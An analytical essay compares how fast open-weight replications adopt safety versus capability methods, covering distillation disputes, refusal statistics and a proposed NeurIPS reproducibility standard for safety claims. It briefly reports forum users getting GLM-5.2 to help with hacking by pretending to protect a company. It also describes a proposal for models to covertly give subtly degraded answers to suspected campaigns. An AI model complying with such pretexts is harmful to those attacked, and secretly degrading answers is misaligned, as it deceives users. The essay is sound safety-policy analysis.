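Biology was the exception in that survey. Open models had notably lower safety scores there, and two other groups of testers found the same weakness. GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the US models did. In SecureBio's test of 52 models, the most cautious closed model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, and even the strictest answered 75%, so over-refusal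 doesn't explain the difference. SecureBio argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while permissive open models are only about four months behind them in capability.

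## Whether capability methods spread faster than alignment methods, and why

The leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at cyberattacks. Nobody has a similar figure for safety training, partly because the spread of a method can mean two things. Method lag is the time from a method's publication until outsiders first rebuild it, and adoption lag is the time until the main replications use it by default. Outsiders may rebuild a method within weeks, yet hardly anyone may use it afterward.

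### How long the rebuilds took

The table gives method lags for two capability methods and two safety methods. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions.

| Original method | Published | Outside version | Published | Method lag | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (capability) | January 2022 | Alpaca | 13 March 2023 | 13½ months | Human feedback, reinforcement learning |
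| DeepSeek-R1 (capability) | 20 January 2025 | Open-R1's first dataset and 7B model | 10 February 2025 | 3 weeks | Everything except mathematics; reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1 (capability) | 20 January 2025 | OpenR1-Distill-7B | 26 May 2025 | 18 weeks | General samples; reinforcement learning |
| Constitutional AI (safety) | December 2022 | Hugging Face's open version | 1 February 2024 | 13½ months | AI comparison of new answers |
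| Deliberative alignment (safety) | 20 December 2024 | STAR-1 | 2 April 2025 | 15 weeks | Reinforcement learning |

The time outsiders took to reproduce a method depended more on the year than on whether the method was for capability or safety. They took more than a year to reproduce each of the two early methods and about four months for each of the two later ones. However, if Open-R1's first dataset counts as the rebuild of R1, capability spread about five times as fast as safety in 2025.

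It is doubtful whether this counts as a rebuild, though. Hugging Face announced that a 7B model trained on the dataset matched DeepSeek's distilled model. The Hugging Face model scored 90.6 on MATH-500, against 91.6 for DeepSeek's, and 36.7 on AIME 2024, against 43.3, a gap of two problems out of 30. When Hugging Face later sampled 64 answers per problem, DeepSeek's model scored about 51, so the February figures were rough. The May model matches the original more closely and is a fairer end point.

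Alpaca is also an awkward case, because it was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022. If that model counts as the original, the lag shrinks to three and a half months. OpenAI had presented InstructGPT as alignment research, and Alpaca reproduced InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions without the human feedback OpenAI had used to teach that ability.

The Constitutional AI date is also debatable. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes Dromedary, an open model trained with 16 written principles and released only five months after Anthropic's paper. Its developers left Constitutional AI's self-critique and reinforcement learning for future work, so Dromedary is related to the method but does not replicate it.

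Much of each lag was spent waiting for a suitable open model. Taori and colleagues name a strong pretrained model as one of the two things an academic group lacked, and they released Alpaca less than three weeks after Meta released LLaMA. Hugging Face built its version of Constitutional AI on Mistral 7B Instruct, which was then four months old. Wang and colleagues used R1 to write STAR-1's reasoning traces and finished ten weeks after R1 came out. Counting from the release of the model each project needed, the early capability method (Alpaca) was clearly faster than the early safety method (Constitutional AI). The 2025 comparison with STAR-1 could go either way, since Open-R1 took three weeks or 18, depending on which release counts.

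Outsiders have sometimes rebuilt safety methods about as quickly as capability methods, but the evidence is only two pairs of famous cases. The comparison also makes safety methods seem to spread faster than they do, because it leaves out methods that nobody rebuilt, which have no lag to measure. One example is DeepSeek's harmlessness stage, which none of the R1 replications covered here rebuilt.

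### Which methods people went on to use

The difference in adoption is much larger. Collecting long reasoning traces had become standard practice within three weeks of R1's release. By 10 February 2025, Hugging Face could list four other public datasets made for the same purpose as its own, including OpenThoughts-114k and LIMO.

Safety data had no such uptake. OpenR1-Distill-7B came out almost eight weeks after STAR-1, and OpenThinker3 followed soon after. Neither used STAR-1 or any other safety dataset, so their adoption lag can't be calculated. Their developers may have settled on the training data before STAR-1 appeared, but Ai2's larger safety datasets had been public since 2024.

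Download counts suggest the same difference in demand. In May 2026, Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Math* collection page showed 15,100 downloads and 735 likes for the mathematics dataset. That July, Wang and colleagues' page showed 132 downloads and 12 likes for STAR-1. Hugging Face's download counts normally cover about a month and include automated downloads, so the exact ratio means little.

The hundredfold gap in downloads applies to training data, which a group needs to build its own model, but not to finished models. The 7B model with STAR-1 training had 167 downloads, compared with 71 for Open-R1's first 7B model. This isn't evidence that people prefer safety, because they have better reasoning models to download than that Open-R1 model.

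Ai2 included safety training by default in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, as did Microsoft in Phi-4-reasoning. The gap is therefore between community rebuilds of reasoning models and other developers' models at least as much as between safety and capability methods.

### Why replications leave safety out

Hugging Face published a working version of Constitutional AI in February 2024, then left safety data out of Open-R1 a year later. The company already had the code and the data, so a lack of know-how can't explain the omission. Six other explanations remain, and they don't all explain the same thing.

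The first reason is that a program can check answers to math problems, while grading responses for safety requires judgment. For its first dataset, Hugging Face had R1 write at least two solutions to each of 400,000 problems and used a program called Math Verify to compare the final answers with known ones. At least one solution was correct for 55% of the problems. The team could eventually generate 300,000 solutions a day with 512 graphics processors. For safety, Wang and colleagues had to write policies and pay for GPT-4o to grade every response, and only 6% got full marks.

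But mathematics needed some judgment as well. Math Verify couldn't parse every correct answer, so Hugging Face had a Llama model judge the rejected ones, which recovered 28,000 problems. Once somebody has built a safety dataset, the next group doesn't have to repeat the judging. The lack of an automatic check plausibly explains why outsiders haven't rebuilt the reinforcement-learning stages of R1's harmlessness training and of deliberative alignment, where a model could learn to exploit a weak judge. But it doesn't explain well why they would ignore 1,000 finished examples.

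Leaderboards may matter more. The news items in Hugging Face's project log are about reasoning, such as a 7B model beating Claude 3.7 Sonnet on programming olympiad problems. The team also re-ran DeepSeek's six distilled models on four benchmarks to check that it could reproduce the published scores, but DeepSeek's preprint contained no safety scores to reproduce. Tülu 3 is a contrasting case that fits this explanation, because safety counted towards the overall average that Ai2 was trying to raise.

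The focus on capability benchmarks may not fully explain why replications leave out safety training. Guha and colleagues measured the loss of refusal in the OpenThinker models and released them anyway, so measuring safety doesn't change a recipe unless the team counts the result as part of success. Safety data can also raise an ordinary benchmark score. In Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), adding a modest share of safety examples raised the model's MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38. The team thought this was probably because a strong chat model had written the examples. Whatever the cause, a team trying to improve its MT-Bench score had no reason to leave them out.

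Another explanation is that laboratories keep their safety data and policies private. The models in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reason over the company's internal policies, so outsiders had to write substitutes. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) find in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that developers who claim their alignment training worked almost never release the reward model or training pipeline.

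But DeepSeek kept its reasoning traces private too, and this delayed outsiders by only about three weeks because they asked R1 for new ones. Anthropic was unusually open. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the principles behind its model, and Hugging Face could use Anthropic's example constitution and its public collection of harmful prompts. Hugging Face's rebuild still took about four times as long as STAR-1, whose developers had much less to copy from. Secrecy probably makes safety rebuilds less faithful, since nobody can recover the text of a policy just by collecting a model's refusals, but it doesn't seem to determine whether anyone attempts them.

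Developers may also expect safety training to reduce accuracy or drive away users. The accuracy loss ranges from 31 points in the worst experiment to roughly zero with newer methods. A developer choosing a method in 2026 therefore had much less reason to worry than one who knew only the early results.

Refusals of harmless requests have proved harder to avoid. Wang and colleagues published 915 harmless examples to reduce over-refusal after STAR-1 training, but those had 15 downloads when the main set had 132. Most people who train on STAR-1 therefore seem to skip the correction, which will make safety training appear to cause more over-refusal than it has to. Over-refusal drives users away, as when Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 in July 2026. But the risk of losing users explains companies' choices better than those of research groups without customers.

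Much of the safety gap between open replications and closed products comes from protections outside the commercial models' weights. In *CyberDualEval*, nearly all of the closed models' refusals came from filters, which a group rebuilding a model cannot copy. Such protections can't explain the OpenThinker and Sky-T1 results, because the original models' weights were also downloadable and the replications still refused less.

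The last explanation is that nobody is accountable for what a research model does. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic use, and Apple left testing to whoever used OpenELM, but such conditions don't bind someone who trains a new copy from the public recipe. Ai2 provides the best evidence. It gave its main reasoning model safety training, but not the experimental Olmo 3 versions it made to study reinforcement learning. It had the same data and tests available for both, so the purpose of the release made the difference.

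However, purpose and accountability are hard to separate. An experimental model has fewer users to protect, and its developers may also want a simple recipe. Accountability alone clearly isn't sufficient. Z.ai runs a commercial service, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-development tasks.

Laboratory secrecy and the lack of automatic checks help explain why outside versions of safety methods are incomplete, and external filters explain part of the gap with closed models. The most likely reason safety methods are less widely adopted than capability methods is that most replication projects set out to study reasoning and judged their results on it.

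### The dispute over distillation

The replications have acquired reasoning ability mainly through distillation, which became a national security issue in 2026. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee.

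The White House followed in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as American companies got better at detecting distillation.

In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the most detailed accusation. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept distillation in general as a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale of the extraction, the use of proxies and resold accounts to get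 round restrictions, and the breach of the American companies' terms.

They also say that DeepSeek used such campaigns to train R1 and V3. If so, R1 is itself partly a copy, and models such as OpenThinker are copies of that copy. Scientific American reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's researchers had denied one version of this claim, telling the reviewers of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. The researchers did accept that the web pages used in pretraining contained some AI-generated text.

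China has denied the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and TechRadar quotes the embassy as saying Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the model they copy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but experiments with open models can test part of it. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of several small models. The table gives the average percentage of safe responses.

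| Model family | Ordinary chat model | Distilled from R1 | Distilled from R1, then trained on STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 81.6 | 35.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 80.7 | 45.4 | 93.3 |
| Llama 8B | 85.0 | 55.7 | 94.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 86.5 | 64.5 | 95.6 |

The distilled models were 22 to 46 points less safe than the ordinary chat models. Most of that gap is due to the distilled models starting from base models and never getting the safety training the chat models had, so it isn't strong support for Anthropic's position. Sky-T1 is better evidence because it ended up far less safe than the teacher model whose reasoning it copied.

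The last column of the table, however, supports the conclusion that distillation passes on safe behaviour when the person doing it asks the teacher for it. The safest models in the table were distilled from R1 twice, first mainly on mathematics and code, and then on STAR-1's examples, which R1 generated from harmful requests accompanied by a written policy. Similarly, Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT became less toxic.

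However, copying refusals doesn't always make a model safer. Gemma-2-2B gave more unsafe answers after researchers trained it only on o1-mini's refusals. None of these experiments used Claude or the other closed models that the US agencies named, and none reproduced a campaign with millions of exchanges.

Whether distillation is permitted makes no technical difference to whether safety training carries over. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone distil R1, and the OpenThinker models still lost much of their refusal behaviour. A company that breaks the rules may be more likely to collect only the valuable material, and the US agencies describe campaigns aimed at reasoning and other specialised abilities. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for the data these companies collected, but less so for the models they released, because a company can add its own safety training afterwards.

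According to Axios, Graphistry suspects that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests, but nobody outside Z.ai knows whether those refusals came from Claude, GPT-5.5 or Z.ai's own training. Even if Z.ai did train on the American models' answers, it could not have copied the companies' filters and account checks that way.

According to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026), the agencies want American companies to subtly alter their responses, without telling the user, when they are confident that a request is part of a malicious campaign. This defence might make models trained on these responses less capable, but it might also make them less truthful, because a model trained on subtly wrong answers will learn to give them. Any researcher whom a company flags by mistake would also get bad data without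 knowing it. There are no published results yet on how the defence affects capability or truthfulness.

### The case for open models

Open release has also helped safety research a great deal. Taori and colleagues argued in 2023 that it would, at a time when academics could not study any model that came close to the closed ones. They expected a public recipe, data and weights to allow controlled experiments on how instruction-following models behave and fail.

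The cases since then largely support them. Both safety rebuilds in the table of lags needed an open model to train, and STAR-1 also needed one to write its examples. Cao and colleagues had to read the hidden states of 138 fine-tuned models to find that the models could still recognise harmful requests, and Li and colleagues removed individual neurons. A company's hosted service normally doesn't let users do either.

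Some supporters of open weights argue that they help safety research more than capability research. They reason that many safety researchers need a finished model to examine, while capability researchers mostly want to know how to train a better one, and the weights reveal little about that. This is persuasive for work on a model's internals. But R1 is a large exception on the capability side, because outsiders needed only its outputs to transfer much of its reasoning ability to small models.

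A related argument is that safety results don't have to depend on advances in capability. If researchers can make progress on small or older models, a delay at the frontier would barely slow safety research, and slow progress on safety owes more to a lack of effort than to a lack of access. The evidence is mixed. ThinkSafe greatly reduced harmful answers in a model with only 4 billion parameters. But results from small models don't always hold for larger ones. The reasoning data that weakened refusal in Qwen2.5-7B had no such effect at 14B. Outsiders also couldn't try deliberative alignment on an open model until there were open models that reasoned well enough.

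The same access helps attackers. Axios found users of Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, in some cases just by claiming they were protecting a company. A security consultant told Axios that most of the AI-written malware found so far wasn't very good, so in mid-2026 the harm was still mostly potential.

Open models have increased the supply of safety methods, but it's much less clear that they have increased the use of those methods. The groups best placed to apply STAR-1 or Ai2's datasets were the ones building open reasoning models, and most of them did not include these datasets in their training recipes.

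### A proposed standard for safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues want to make safety results easier for outsiders to check and repeat. They propose that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, set reproducibility rules for papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough or has adequate safeguards. They argue that the field's current standards of evidence are backwards. A paper on image recognition usually comes with code and a fixed test set, while a claim that a model can't help build a weapon may come with only a paragraph of prose.

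Authors would have to list every such claim and assign it to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with the prompts, code, grading rules and exact model version | Anything the results support |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
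| Restricted | Nobody outside the developer | Background only, and never that a model is safe to release |

They would also have to state which version of the model they tested and whether filters were on. That alone would improve comparisons between open and closed models. Much of the confusion over GLM-5.2 arose because testers compared bare weights with complete products.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would begin with five questions on the conference's existing checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven academics and government researchers would review confidential evidence for at most five papers. The third year would add labels on accepted papers and penalties that could include rejection without review.

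The obvious objection is that some evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as prompts that test a model's knowledge of weapons. The controlled tier answers this reasonably well, since doctors and security researchers already submit sensitive material to confidential review. A harder problem is that companies could publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that laboratories want the legitimacy of peer review, and that if a company can't meet even the controlled standard, that is itself informative. R1's history suggests this reply is only partly right. Peer review did get DeepSeek to disclose much more about safety, but by then outsiders had been copying the preprint for eight months.

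The rules would also miss many of the models discussed here. They apply mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1 was made, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and saw 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴.

That is a third of the threshold. For smaller models, Vishwarupe and colleagues include a second test, which covers papers that report on dangerous capabilities or defend the release of a widely used model. It would probably cover DeepSeek's later safety report. It would not cover the January preprint or the Open-R1 pages, which contain no claim that the models were safe.

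Replications would benefit mainly indirectly. If a laboratory published its prompts, its judge's instructions and the exact version it tested, outsiders could run the same refusal test on their copy, as they already do with the AIME math test. But a team that says nothing about safety would have no new obligations, and stricter rules for teams that do discuss it could encourage more of them to say nothing.
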